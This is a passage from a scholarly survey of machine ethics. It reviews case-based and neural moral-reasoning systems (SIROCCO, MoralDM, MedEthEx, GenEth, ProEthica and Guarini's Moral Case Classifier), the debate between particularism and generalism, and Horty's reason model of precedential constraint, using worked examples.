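McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, uses decisions from engineering ethics. According to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), its Board of Ethical Review has existed since 1954, consists of seven licensed engineers, and has issued more than 650 opinions on how the society's code applies to particular circumstances.

The code contains very general principles, such as that engineers must put public safety first. Listing the exact conditions under which such a principle applies is nearly impossible, so McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, proposes defining it by its uses. When experts justify a decision, they connect the principle with particular facts, and over many decisions these connections gradually show what the principle covers. Suppose the board finds that an engineer endangered the public by keeping quiet about corroded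 beams because his client had asked for confidentiality. Its opinion connects public safety with a known hazard, a client's request and the engineer's silence. If another engineer hides faulty wiring at a client's request, the same combination of facts suggests that the principle is relevant.

SIROCCO takes a new case written in a limited formal language, matches it against the stored decisions, and returns the principles and past cases most likely to bear on it. McLaren ran an ablation experiment, comparing SIROCCO with a version that lacked the connections between principles and facts. The full version predicted the relevant principles and cases better. It also did better than a full-text retrieval program, which had no such information to use, but worse than an ethics review board given the same task.

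The ablation is the more informative test because both versions of SIROCCO had the same cases, so the difference in their results came from the experts' record of which facts made a principle apply. This fits the philosophical arguments, which concluded that cases are much more useful when the reasons come with them. The comparison with full-text retrieval is harder to interpret because a person had already read each case and picked out its facts for SIROCCO, while the retrieval program had to work from the wording.

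McLaren built SIROCCO to advise people and left the decision to them. He thought that problems in ethics were too poorly defined for a program to deduce answers, so he designed it to supply material from which a person could reach a conclusion and argue for it. More mistakes are tolerable in a retrieval program than in one that decides, because an engineer can ignore an irrelevant precedent, although she may never learn about a relevant one that the program missed. One could still object that some narrow areas of ethics are well enough defined for a program to go further, and that advice in line with past decisions would be useful to an engineer even if the program could not prove it correct.

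### MoralDM

MoralDM does choose between actions. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, wanted it to make the same choices as people in psychology experiments, including choices that lead to more deaths. In one experiment, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Redirecting it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Most participants preferred not to redirect it. Psychologists explain this by "sacred values", such as human life, which people refuse to trade against other things. When an act would violate one, people focus less on numbers and tend to prefer doing nothing.

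The experimenters rewrote each story in simplified English, and a language program, with some human help, translated it into logical formulas. MoralDM then applied a set of rules to detect sacred values and calculated the value of each option in lives. Redirecting the convoy scores 1,000 − 100 = 900, and doing nothing scores −900. MoralDM treats two scores *a* and *b* as close when

|*a* − *b*| ≤ *k* × max(|*a*|, |*b*|),

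where *k* lies between 0 and 1, and a larger *k* makes the program less sensitive to numbers. The options are then ranked as follows:

- If no sacred value is at stake, the higher score wins.
- If one is at stake and the scores are close, the program picks the option that does not violate it.
- If one is at stake and the scores are far apart, the higher score wins after all.

In the famine case, the sacred value raises *k* from 0 to 1. MoralDM then classes the scores as close and leaves the convoy alone, as most participants did. By the published formula, however, the scores should not count as close, because they differ by 1,800 and the formula allows a gap of only 900 even when *k* is 1. Presumably the program used a variant of the formula that the paper does not give.

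A second part of MoralDM reasons by analogy. It uses the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program based on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory that a good analogy preserves relations between things, especially relations that are linked to one another, for example by cause and effect. In one stored case, a road-safety programme saves 50 lives a year, and moving its funds elsewhere would save 200 lives but lose those 50. The engine matches moving the funds to redirecting the convoy, and the 50 people to the 100, because they have the same places in the two chains of cause and effect. The stored case also contains a decision to do nothing, so the engine infers the corresponding decision for the convoy. MoralDM accepts this inference only if the cases are similar enough overall and the choices' scores are close in both cases or far apart in both. If several stored cases qualify, the program picks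 the choice with the most support. If the analogy and the rules disagree, it follows the rules.

Structure-mapping partly answers the objection that nobody can compare cases without a prior view of which similarities matter. It supplies a fairly general view, since the engine would line up causes in a physics problem in the same way. But the information that a life matters more than a lorry came from the stored list of sacred values and the rules for finding them, not from causal structure.

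In the first experiment, MoralDM matched the participants' choices in all eight scenarios, although its analogies alone failed in three. In the second, it matched 11 of 12; its analogies alone also matched 11, and its rules alone matched 8. The most interesting success was a dilemma about Israeli settlements. The rules could not identify the land as sacred to some of the people involved, but MoralDM could still decide by analogy with other cases, including one in which a nature reserve was a sacred value.

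In the third experiment, the team tested the analogical part with libraries made from every possible combination of one to seven of the eight solved cases. It gave more correct answers as the library grew, mostly because it found an answer more often. The share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

These results are weaker than they look. The language program could not translate 8 of the 12 scenarios in the second experiment, so the researchers encoded those by hand. Decisions counted as correct if they agreed with the participants, so the scores measure how well MoralDM imitates people, including any mistakes they make. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (Blass and Forbus, 2015), a later paper from the same laboratory, notes that the right answer in the group's dilemmas was always "do nothing", apart from eight cases selected for that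 study. A program that always recommended doing nothing would get a perfect score on such dilemmas.

### Single cases or generalisations

Blass and Forbus chose their eight cases to be easy to confuse. In one, a bomb in a restaurant will kill nine guests unless somebody throws it onto the patio, where it will kill one. In another, somebody can save the nine by throwing one guest onto the bomb. Most people accept the first act and reject the second. The usual explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms as side effects of preventing a greater harm but forbids using a harm as the means. The eight cases form four such pairs, so a program that relies on surface similarity will tend to match each case with its partner, which has the opposite verdict.

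One study compared reasoning from single stored cases, or exemplars, with reasoning from generalisations. To make a generalisation, the program merges similar cases and gives each fact a probability equal to the share of those cases in which it holds. If it merges a case about a bomb on a patio with one in which somebody diverts a trolley towards one person, "there is a bomb" gets a probability of 0.5 and "the harm is a side effect" gets 1. As the program merges more cases, the probabilities of details such as the bomb fall below a cutoff, and it ignores those details in later comparisons.

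Four versions of the program attempted each case with every possible library drawn from the other seven cases. One used only generalisations, one used only exemplars, and one used both. These three first ran a quick search that selected at most three promising matches. The fourth, a benchmark, compared the new case in full with every stored exemplar, which would take far too long with a large memory.

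With up to four stored cases, the three quick versions, which used generalisations, exemplars or a mixture, did about equally well. With five to seven, the version that used only generalisations did better than the other two, and across the whole experiment it did exactly as well as the exhaustive benchmark. It also needed fewer attempts to find a usable match. When the library held all seven other cases, every version except the one that used only exemplars got all eight cases right.

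Blass and Forbus conclude that their program followed the doctrine of double effect without being given it explicitly, which is true only in a narrow sense. Before the program compared any cases, hand-written rules had determined whether each option violated a protected value (also called a sacred value), how many people it affected, whether it was an act or an omission, and whether the harm was a means or a side effect. The doctrine depends on this last distinction. Each stored case also came with its right answer and a formula specifying which of these facts justified it. The program found the stored justification that fitted a new case, but it did not discover that the difference between means and side effects mattered.

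Also, the program could only answer correctly or give no answer, because it rejected any match that implied something already recorded as false in the new case and tried the next one. The experiment therefore supports the claim that generalisations make it easier to find the right precedent in memory once somebody has marked the relevant facts.

### MedEthEx and GenEth

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, thought that comparing cases was not enough and that a machine should be able to justify its decisions by citing a principle. But they also thought that philosophers had not yet worked out how to balance conflicting duties. Their 2006 program MedEthEx therefore learns a principle from cases on which ethicists agree and then applies it.

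The program deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The three duties involved are to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. For each option, an encoder rates each duty on a scale from +2 (fully satisfied) to −2 (seriously violated). The program then subtracts one option's ratings from the other's.

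Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a life-threatening infection, because he has an irrational fear of the drug. An encoder might rate the options like this:

| Duty | Try again | Accept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Avoid harm | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Do good | +2 | −2 | +4 |

Accepting gets only +1 for autonomy because a choice based on an irrational fear is not fully autonomous. If ethicists agree that the worker should try again, the program receives the differences (−2, +4, +4) as an example of a better option compared with a worse one. It also receives the reverse, (+2, −4, −4), as an example of a worse option compared with a better one.

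The program learns by inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. It starts with the rule that every option is better than every other, which is too broad. It could rule out the reversed example by requiring a difference of at least +1 on avoiding harm. Suppose a second patient, who fully understands the consequences, refuses the same drug because of a long-held religious conviction. Accepting his decision gets +2 for autonomy, so the differences for trying again become (−3, +4, +4). If ethicists say that the worker should accept his decision, the rule is still too broad. The program can fix this by also requiring a difference of at least −2 on autonomy. To cover the cases where accepting is better, it needs a separate clause, for example that an option is better if its difference on autonomy is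 at least +3.

The program received four cases and the reverse of each. From these it derived the principle that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm, even slightly, or seriously violate the duty to do good. The Andersons say nobody had stated this principle before, although ethicists' judgments already implied it.

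The notation allowed 18 cases of this dilemma, and the principle gave the expected answer in all 14 that the program had not seen. This is a good result on a very small problem. If the 18 cases come from two levels of autonomy, three levels of harm and three levels of benefit, the principle gives "try again" in 7 and "accept" in 11, so a program that always answered "accept" would get 11 of the 18 right. The expected answers came from a discussion of similar cases by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and the Andersons assumed that other bioethicists would agree.

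The principle also worked outside the cases that produced it. The Andersons used it in EthEl, a program that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters the greatest harm that a missed dose could cause, the greatest benefit the patient could lose, and how many hours each would take. The ratings change as the hours pass, until the principle favours reminding the patient over leaving them alone. If the patient ignores the reminders and the stakes keep rising, it eventually favours telling the doctor. EthEl therefore acts on a principle drawn from judged cases without anyone approving each step. But people had decided that the same duties apply in this dilemma, and that telling the doctor corresponds to trying again in the original one.

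The Andersons' machine, EthEl, in effect works the way Scott Brewer thought lawyers reason by analogy. Once it has its rule, it no longer needs the cases.

GenEth is the Andersons' general tool for producing principles of this kind in other domains. Their website, *Machine Ethics*, lists the steps: collect cases on which people agree, work out which features and duties are relevant, derive a principle that balances the duties, and put it into a system that can act on it and defend its choices. The second step comes closest to dealing with missing features. If two cases have identical ratings but ethicists give them opposite verdicts, no rule based only on those ratings can match both verdicts. Either one verdict is mistaken or the notation leaves something out. A program can detect this conflict, but an ethicist has to reread the two stories to identify any missing feature or duty.

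The method also can't detect a missing feature that never produces a clash. Suppose every patient in the training cases who refused for religious reasons had relatives who supported them. The ratings don't cover relatives' views, so the program would learn its principle without them, and nobody would find out whether those views mattered until an ethicist judged the case of a religious patient whose family objected.

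### The person who writes the case down

Dehghani and colleagues call the risk in this hand-coding *tailorability*. An experimenter who knows the right answer may unintentionally describe a case in a way that leads the program to it. MoralDM reduced this risk by using simplified English and a knowledge base from outside the laboratory, but the experimenters still chose which facts to keep when they rewrote the stories.

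In Plato's story of the borrowed weapons, an encoder who thinks to record the owner's madness has already supplied most of the moral insight. If encoders described the cases before learning the verdicts, they would find it harder to tailor the descriptions, though they could still guess most verdicts from the stories.

*Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) describes ProEthica, a newer system that uses a language model for part of this job. ProEthica searches the same archive of engineering decisions as SIROCCO. The language model reads each case and sorts the information it extracts into nine preset components, including roles, principles and actions. The system compares cases one component at a time, so a user can see whether two cases are similar because they involve the same principle or only because both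 involve a consulting engineer. In a test on 119 cases, this kind of structured comparison was 3 to 8 times as likely as random selection to recover the precedents that the board had cited, and it also did better than a method that compared whole sections of text.

ProEthica removes much of the hand-coding by using a language model to find the roles and principles in ordinary prose, which none of the earlier programs could do. The size of the improvement is hard to judge from a multiple of chance, though. If random selection found 1 precedent in 20, then 3 to 8 times as many would still be only 15% to 40%. The archive is also an easier source than a bare story, because the board's published opinions already discuss which principles apply and why. An engineer with a new problem would have no such opinion to give the program.

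## A neural network trained to classify moral cases

A neural network can learn from moral cases without being given a list of reasons. Its simple units pass numbers to one another through connections of different strengths, and training adjusts those strengths until the outputs match those the trainer wants. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, trained a small network called the Moral Case Classifier on brief descriptions of killings and deaths, each with a verdict, and analysed the result in the journal *Topoi* in 2013. He wanted to know whether the network had learned anything like a moral principle. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy had suggested that such networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without principles.

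### Whether moral learning needs principles

Generalists think that morality is best understood in terms of principles, and particularists deny this. Ross accepted contributory standards, for example that having promised to do something counts in favour of doing it, but saw little use in looking for total standards, which have no exceptions. Dancy rejects both kinds of standard.

His main argument is holism about reasons, the view that a feature can count for an act in one case, against it in another and not at all in a third. Atomists think a reason always counts the same way. *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, an online essay, gives an example much like the one about the stolen weapons. A holist can say that the thief's demand has stopped being a reason at all, rather than being a reason that the neighbour's claim outweighs.

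Cecchini (2020), in *Problems for hard moral particularism*, sets out the argument from holism to particularism. Its first premise is that everyday reasons depend on context. Rain is a reason to refuse a walk, but for someone who loves walking in the rain it is a reason to go. The second premise is that moral reasons are not a special kind of reason. The argument concludes that moral reasons also depend on context, so none of them counts the same way everywhere. Cecchini doubts both premises. Against the first, boiling water is a reason to put in the pasta, whatever the amount or shape. Against the second, moral choices may need more stable reasons than a choice about a walk, because people have to share and explain those reasons to live together.

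The last step is doubtful too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports generalists' reply that reasons may vary in a regular way that a principle could describe. For example, a person's demand for an item might count in favour of returning it to him unless he stole it. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any such principle would be a "cosmic accident".

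Holism also makes moral learning hard to explain. A child who hears adults call some acts right and others wrong soon applies the words to acts nobody has discussed with her. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), stress how closely moral judgments follow descriptive facts. Someone may think an act wrong because it broke a promise, change her mind when she learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and change it back when she learns that many more people died as a result. If right acts shared no describable pattern, it would be hard to see what the child could have learned from the adults' examples.

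Dancy's reply, *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, appeared in 1999, a year before his critics' chapter. He accepts that the charge needs an answer, but denies that learning from examples requires similarities that only a generalist can allow. According to Guarini, he pointed to neural networks at this point. A network follows rules when it updates its units and connections, but none of these rules is about morality. Paul Churchland makes a related case in *Rules*. He compares moral knowledge to the skills of a pianist or a chess master, and argues that no living creature could search a huge stock of rules for the relevant ones and apply them in real time.

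### How the classifier works

The network has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and 1 output unit. Every phrase that can appear in a case has its own pattern of numbers across the input units. There are patterns for two people (Jack and Jill), two acts (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. The network processes "Jill kills Jack to make money" as follows:

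1. The input units take on the pattern for "Jill", and the hidden units compute their own values from it.
2. The context units copy the hidden units' values, so the network has a record of the case so far.
3. The input units take on the pattern for "kills". The hidden units now combine it with the record in the context units, and the context units copy the result.
4. The same thing happens for "Jack" and "to make money", after which the hidden units represent the whole case.
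5. The output unit turns the hidden units' values into one number. The target is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one, so here it is −1.

Guarini trained the network in two ways. In straight training, the target stays at 0 until the last phrase. In subcase training, the network must also classify the case while it is still incomplete. Suppose a case reads "Jill kills Jack in self-defence; many innocents suffer", and the trainer thinks the suffering makes the act impermissible. The target might be 1 after "in self-defence" and −1 after "many innocents suffer". Subcase training was always faster, and it trained some networks that straight training could not.

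Guarini trained the 2013 version on 59 cases and tested it on another 267. The test cases recombined phrases from the training cases, so they showed whether the network could handle new combinations, but not whether it could handle a new kind of consideration.

### Measuring how alike two cases are

After training, each case corresponds to 24 numbers, one for each hidden unit, which locate it as a point in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini treats nearness in this space as moral similarity. The arrangement was a by-product of learning the verdicts, since the training didn't specify which cases were alike. He thinks something similar may happen in children, since adults rarely teach them which things are alike.

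To see the arrangement, he used principal component analysis, which rotates the space so that the first axis follows the direction in which the cases differ most, the second follows the next largest difference, and so on. He then drew each case as a cone whose position, height, width, tilt and colours showed its values on the first 14 axes. The first axis separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents generally moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way.

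He also needed a way to measure how close a case is to a whole group of cases, and chose Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how spread out the group is. For a case with coordinates *x* and a group whose average is *μ*, it is

*D* = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)],

where Σ is the group's covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies within the group and how the coordinates vary together. With a single coordinate, this is just the distance from the average divided by the group's standard deviation.

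Suppose the permissible cases have an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the impermissible cases have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. A new case at 1 is 5 units from the permissible average and 3 from the impermissible one. Mahalanobis distance divides each of these by the group's standard deviation, because a given distance from the average is less unusual in a more scattered group. The results are 5/2 = 2.5 and 3/1 = 3, so by this measure the new case is closer to the permissible cases.

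### Killing to escape an imposed burden

Guarini's main example comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 defence of abortion. Thomson imagines that music lovers kidnap you and connect your kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself in the next nine months. She thinks you may disconnect yourself, and that a pregnancy caused by rape is similar enough for abortion to be permissible too. Some opponents reply that disconnecting yourself only lets the violinist die, whereas abortion is killing.

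The training labels followed these opponents in treating it as permissible to allow someone to die to escape an imposed burden, but impermissible to kill someone to escape one. Guarini himself takes no side on abortion. In the case he examined most closely, Jill kills Jack, who stands for the fetus, to free herself from an imposed burden, and is spared nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified the case as impermissible, as it was trained to do, but the case was closer by Mahalanobis distance to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

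The features could have worked in three ways: killing counted in favour of the act and freedom from the burden against it, killing counted against it and freedom in its favour, or the combination counted as an indivisible whole. To decide between these explanations, Guarini gave the network incomplete cases. It classified "Jack kills Jill", with no motive or consequence, as impermissible, although it had never trained on a case that short. He then replaced the act with a pattern of numbers that the network had never received, and it classified the resulting case, "Jill _____ Jack and freedom from imposed burden results", as permissible.

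These tests favour the second explanation, but killing and freedom could still merge into an indivisible whole when they occur together. Guarini argues that such a merger would not explain how the cases are arranged. Adding killing to a case reliably moves it one way along the first axis, and adding freedom from a burden moves it the other way. He concludes that the two features keep their directions throughout the network but change in strength. Freedom outweighs killing in the hidden units, which places the case near the permissible ones, but killing outweighs freedom in the connections to the output unit, so the output is "impermissible".

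In his terms, the network has implicit contributory standards. Its connections work as though killing counts against an act, although it contains no sentence saying so. He also checked whether one type of case had outnumbered the other. Killing to escape a burden and allowing someone to die to escape a burden each had 4 training cases and 33 test cases. All the killing cases came out impermissible, and all the cases of allowing someone to die came out permissible.

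### How much came from the labels

The mismatch between the verdict and the distances is weaker evidence than it seems. In a standard network of this kind, the output unit takes a fixed weighted sum of the hidden units' values, so it divides the space with a flat boundary. Mahalanobis distance depends on the average and spread of each group. In the example with one coordinate, if the boundary is at 0, the case at 1 is on the impermissible side but still closer to the permissible group. No feature changed in strength between the two measurements. Guarini accepts that another measure might give different similarities, and replies that contributory standards are compatible with many measures. That is true, but then the mismatch is no reason to think that the network weighs killing and freedom twice.

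The companion chapter, *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013), explains the position of Jill's case by the network's training on many cases with the same motive and consequences, many of which were permissible. The labels on cases with similar features therefore explain the position, rather than the equal counts of killing and allowing to die.

Guarini chose those labels himself. If he had labelled every killing by Jill permissible and every killing by Jack impermissible, the network would presumably have learned to treat "Jill" as counting in favour of an act. His method of analysis would then attribute to it an implicit contributory standard about Jill, although her name is not a moral reason for anything. The analysis can find which features affect the output and in what direction, but whether those features are moral reasons depends on whether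 the trainer was responding to moral reasons when labelling the cases.

Subcase training adds to this problem. When a trainer gives one target before a phrase and another after it, the trainer is almost directly teaching the network what that phrase contributes. Separate contributions are therefore not very surprising in a network trained this way.

A better test of Dancy's suggestion would include a feature that counts in favour of an action in some cases and against it in others. A best man's speech should be funny and a funeral speech usually should not, so the trainer could label a funny wedding speech and a solemn funeral speech appropriate, and the other two combinations inappropriate. Neither humour nor the occasion would then count the same way in every case. Networks with hidden units can learn patterns like this, so neural networks in general need not develop contributory standards.

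But Guarini's experiment does undermine a simple argument for particularism, which is that networks learn no principles because nobody gives them any. The classifier is a counterexample, at least if a steady tendency to count killing against an act is a kind of principle. Dancy could reply that a contributory standard can describe the network even though the network never uses one, just as a formula can describe a cyclist's movements without her knowing it. This reply is fair if particularists claim only that people can judge cases without using principles, but it is much weaker if they also claim that there are no principles to find.

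### Contributions that vary

Holists are right that the importance of a feature depends on what else is true, and Guarini thinks that contributory standards can allow for this. On a strong version, a feature always counts in the same direction and by the same amount. He defends a weak version, on which only the direction stays the same, and he describes four ways in which other facts can affect a feature:

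- An *enabler* allows it to count at all. A promise gives someone a reason to act only if she is able to keep it.
- A *disabler* stops it from counting. If circumstances beyond her control make the promise impossible to keep, breaking it no longer counts against her.
- An *amplifier* makes it count for more. Planning a bank robbery in which the tellers will die makes the killings worse.
- An *attenuator* makes it count for less. In a just war, careful planning may keep the killing within limits, and so make it less bad.

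Planning is an amplifier in one of these examples and an attenuator in the other. A feature can also count in its own right while changing the strength of another. Self-defence, for example, counts in favour of an act and may also reduce how much killing counts against it. These effects are consistent with a weak contributory standard, because killing still counts against the act in every case.

Enablers and disablers are more troublesome because they determine whether the feature counts at all. Guarini therefore requires their list to be surveyable, meaning short enough for someone to use as a premise when deciding what to do. A standard such as "killing counts against an act, except when it doesn't" would be useless. The list of amplifiers and attenuators can be endless, since the standard doesn't specify how much the feature counts.

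The usual way to find a feature's direction is to ask how it would count if nothing else were relevant. Dancy objects that this question makes no sense. Asking how a promise counts by itself means ignoring whether the person can keep it, and without that information there may be no answer. Guarini proposes a modified test that sets aside the other features that count for or against the act but keeps the enablers and disablers. He concedes that this works only if no feature both counts for or against the act and acts as an enabler or disabler.

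The case of the stolen weapons may not meet that condition. The neighbour's claim counts against giving the weapons to the thief, and for a holist it also stops the thief's demand from counting. Under the modified test, the borrower would have to both set the neighbour's claim aside and keep it. Guarini could say that the thief's demand still counts a little and is outweighed, but many people would find that hard to believe.

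The blank-phrase experiment is also an isolation test, and a similar doubt applies to it. The network had to produce some output for the blank, but the blank was an unfamiliar pattern, which is not the same as no act at all. Comparing the result with "Jill _____ Jack to make money" would help show whether the answer "permissible" came from freedom from the burden or from the blank. A particularist would add that a feature may not play the same role in a real case as in an artificial one. Nate Jackson, in *Moral particularism and the role of imaginary cases*, accepts this restriction and uses John Dewey's account of imagination to explain how people can still learn from imaginary cases.

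### Three kinds of holism

Guarini next argues that the more radical kinds of holism cannot explain how people use old cases to judge new ones. The most radical kind, which he calls *ultra holism*, treats killing-to-escape-a-burden as a single whole whose parts contribute nothing. He objects that moral similarity between cases depends on their parts. If the parts contributed nothing, every case would be equally similar to every other, and old verdicts would be no guide to new ones.

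According to *extreme holism*, killing and freedom each count in some direction within a given case, but neither has a usual direction across cases. Suppose a learner has judged one case with features A and B and another with features B, C and D, and now meets a case with A and D. To use what she knows about A and D, she must carry their directions over from the old cases, which treats them as having the usual directions that extreme holists deny. If she cannot carry anything over, she can only repeat her verdicts on cases she has already judged, as a lookup table would.

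This argument is weak for some new cases. A simple program could find the stored case with the most similar description and copy its verdict. It would need information about which features to compare, but not about which way each one counts. If the case with A and B was permissible, it could classify a case with A, B and a trivial detail as permissible too. Guarini's objection is much stronger for unfamiliar combinations such as A with D, where the program could only guess, while people often have a good idea of what to say. Guarini's earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), raises a related doubt about whether Dancy can explain how similarity comes in degrees.

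Dancy himself holds *moderate holism*, on which features can have a default direction that the context can reverse or cancel. Killing, for example, counts against an act by default, and a learner can carry this over to a new case. Dancy identifies defaults by what needs explaining. We need an explanation when killing doesn't count against an act, but not when it does.

Guarini argues against Dancy's test with a case in which a group of people are trapped in a cave because a large man is stuck in the only exit. In the first version, they can save themselves only by killing him. In the second, they can do so by wounding him gravely, and in the third by asking him to make a little more effort. Some of Guarini's colleagues thought that killing stops counting against the act in the first version, because so many lives are at stake. But the first version seems much more like the second than the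 third. It would be perverse to argue that they may kill the man because they may ask him to move. The natural explanation is that killing and wounding still count against the act, but the lives saved outweigh them. Guarini had to explain this to his colleagues even though killing was counting against the act, as it does by default, so he concludes that Dancy's test fails.

The cave cases are good evidence that killing still counts. They are a weaker objection to the test, because Dancy can distinguish persuading someone that killing counts from explaining why it does. Similarly, a doctor may have to show a sceptical patient that his heart is beating normally, but only an abnormal beat needs a special cause.

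The two philosophers' positions are fairly close. Dancy allows default directions, and Guarini allows exceptions to contributory standards, but they disagree about whether anyone can list the exceptions. Guarini describes a position between theirs, on which features have strong tendencies that are indispensable for learning to judge cases but have too many exceptions to state in ordinary language. A mathematical description of the similarity space might still capture these tendencies. He says there is no reason to believe that his own network is like this.

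### Revising a verdict with contrast cases

Guarini writes that the classifier "does not do any high-level reasoning or reflection". It cannot represent its reasons to itself or offer them to others. He distinguishes the implicit reasons that shape quick classification from the explicit reasons that people state and argue about, and suggests that another system might one day extract a network's implicit reasons and make them explicit. That system could make mistakes, just as people are sometimes surprised to learn what their own judgments depend on.

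The difference matters most when someone changes her mind. In 2006 Guarini discussed a method for testing and revising verdicts with contrast cases, similar cases that received different verdicts. The method works much like Campbell and Kumar's moral consistency reasoning. For example, someone might judge that disconnecting the violinist is permissible but that abortion after rape is impermissible. In both cases, force has made one life dependent on another, and the main difference is that disconnecting the violinist allows a death, while abortion is a killing.

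To decide whether this difference justifies opposite verdicts, she needs something like a contributory standard about killing. Guarini concluded that particularists may underestimate certain kinds of principle, even if they are right about other things. The classifier can supply the two verdicts and a measure of how similar the cases are, but it cannot assess whether a difference between them justifies opposite verdicts. To change a verdict, someone must relabel the case and retrain the classifier.

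He does think the distances could suggest which verdict to question. If the abortion case is closer to the permissible cases, the person might reason from the violinist to abortion rather than from abortion to the violinist. This is a reasonable hint about where an argument might persuade her, but a poor guide to what is right, because the distances depend on the labels the method is supposed to test.

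People can do this kind of revision only a few cases at a time. With 100 cases, there are about a million comparisons of the form "this case is more like that one than the other", and using a full truth table to check that they are all consistent would take 2^1,000,000 steps. A network avoids this problem, since comparisons based on distances between fixed points are automatically consistent. But Guarini doubts that a person would learn much if a computer reported only that one verdict made its whole case base more coherent. It would be far more useful to hear which earlier case was similar and why the apparent differences did not matter.

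The classifier also depends on the features in its vocabulary. Guarini compares a rape with an enslavement. Their descriptions may share no phrases, but someone who understands autonomy can see that both acts violate it. A person who learns the concept may suddenly see the cases as alike, while the classifier would need new descriptions and more training. Guarini suggests adding a second system that infers features such as the violation of autonomy and passes them to the classifier. He admits this is too simple, partly because a person's verdict on a case may influence whether she thinks anyone's autonomy is at stake.

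## What a set of decided cases logically commits a system to

Guarini's network had to learn which features counted for or against an act. Formal work on precedent starts with a list of features already labeled this way and studies exactly what a set of decided cases requires of whoever decides the next one. Because the features and their directions are given, the answers can be proved.

The philosopher John Horty published the best-known account, the reason model, in 2011 and developed it the next year with Trevor Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law. Common-law courts must decide consistently with earlier courts, and Horty wanted to define "consistently".

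### How a decision ranks reasons

The model describes each situation as a list of factors, and every factor favours one of two sides. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, sets out the other definitions:

- A *reason* is a set of factors that all favour the same side. Adding a factor never makes a reason weaker.
- A *case* consists of the factors present, the outcome, and the reason the judge gave for it. The judge may leave out some of the factors on the winning side.
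- The decision ranks the judge's reason, and every larger reason that contains it, above every opposing reason present in the case.
- A stock of cases is *consistent* if it contains no two reasons that each outrank the other.
- A judge may decide a new case for one side, on a particular reason, only if the stock is still consistent once it includes the new decision.

If a case has factors *X* and the judge's reason is *R*, an opposing reason *U* ranks below a reason *V* whenever *U* ⊆ *X* and *R* ⊆ *V*.

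### Applying the model to the borrowed weapon

Suppose the owner of the borrowed weapon is angry rather than insane. The borrower promised to return it (p1), and the owner needs it for his work (p2). These factors favour returning it. But the owner is enraged (d1) and has threatened someone (d2), which favour keeping it.

Judge Abbott hears a case with p1, p2 and d1. She orders the borrower to return the weapon, and gives the promise as her reason. Later a judge hears a case with only p1 and d1, because this owner doesn't need the weapon for work. The model settles it as follows:

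1. Abbott's decision ranks {p1} above {d1}.
2. A judge who lets the borrower keep the weapon needs a reason, and the only one available is {d1}.
3. That decision would rank {d1} above every reason for returning the weapon in the new case, including {p1}.
4. The promise and the rage would then each outrank the other, so the judge must order the return.

The owner's work makes no difference, because Abbott did not rely on it.

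If Abbott had given the promise and the work together as her reason, her decision would rank {p1, p2} above {d1}, but it would not settle how the promise alone compares with the rage. In the case with p1 and d1, the later judge could order the return because of the promise or refuse it because of the rage. The facts of Abbott's case and her verdict would be the same, but her decision would constrain later judges less.

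If Abbott cited only the promise, as in the earlier version, a new case with a promise and an owner who is enraged and has also threatened someone (p1, d1 and d2) is open. A judge may order the return because of the promise, which ranks {p1} above {d1, d2}, or refuse it because of the threat, which ranks {d2} above {p1}. Neither ranking contradicts Abbott's. However, the judge may not refuse the return because of the rage alone.

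The judge's choice of reason also affects later cases. If the judge decides against returning the weapon because of the threat alone, a later borrower must also keep a weapon he promised to return to an owner who is calm but has a history of threats. If the judge cites the rage and the threat together, that later case remains undecided.

### What the example proves

The two versions of Abbott's decision prove that facts and verdicts do not determine what a judge is committed to. A program that receives only the facts and the verdict must treat both versions alike, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. Critics of casuistry had argued informally that a list of verdicts doesn't show which features mattered, and here that point follows from a few definitions.

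A program that isn't given Abbott's reason can still infer that the promise and the work together must have outweighed the rage, so a case at least as strong for returning the weapon must have the same outcome. This inference settles few cases. With these four factors, nine cases are possible in which each side has at least one factor in its favour. Abbott's decision settles two of the nine if she cited the promise alone, but only an exact repeat of her own case if she cited both the promise and the work.

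The other seven stay open, so recording the reasons does not make the set of cases complete. Further decisions would close some of the gaps, but somebody has to make them by weighing the factors, because the earlier decisions allow either result in an open case. The model describes the limits within which a judge weighs reasons but contains no method for weighing them.

The proof also depends on assumptions that many moral cases will not meet. Every factor must always favour the same side, which amounts to giving the system a contributory standard for each factor before it processes any cases. Dancy would object to this, and the example partly supports him. A butcher's need for his knife at work counts in favour of returning it, but a highwayman's need for his pistol at work does not. The person coding the cases could replace p2 with two factors, lawful work and criminal work, but only after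 noticing the problem.

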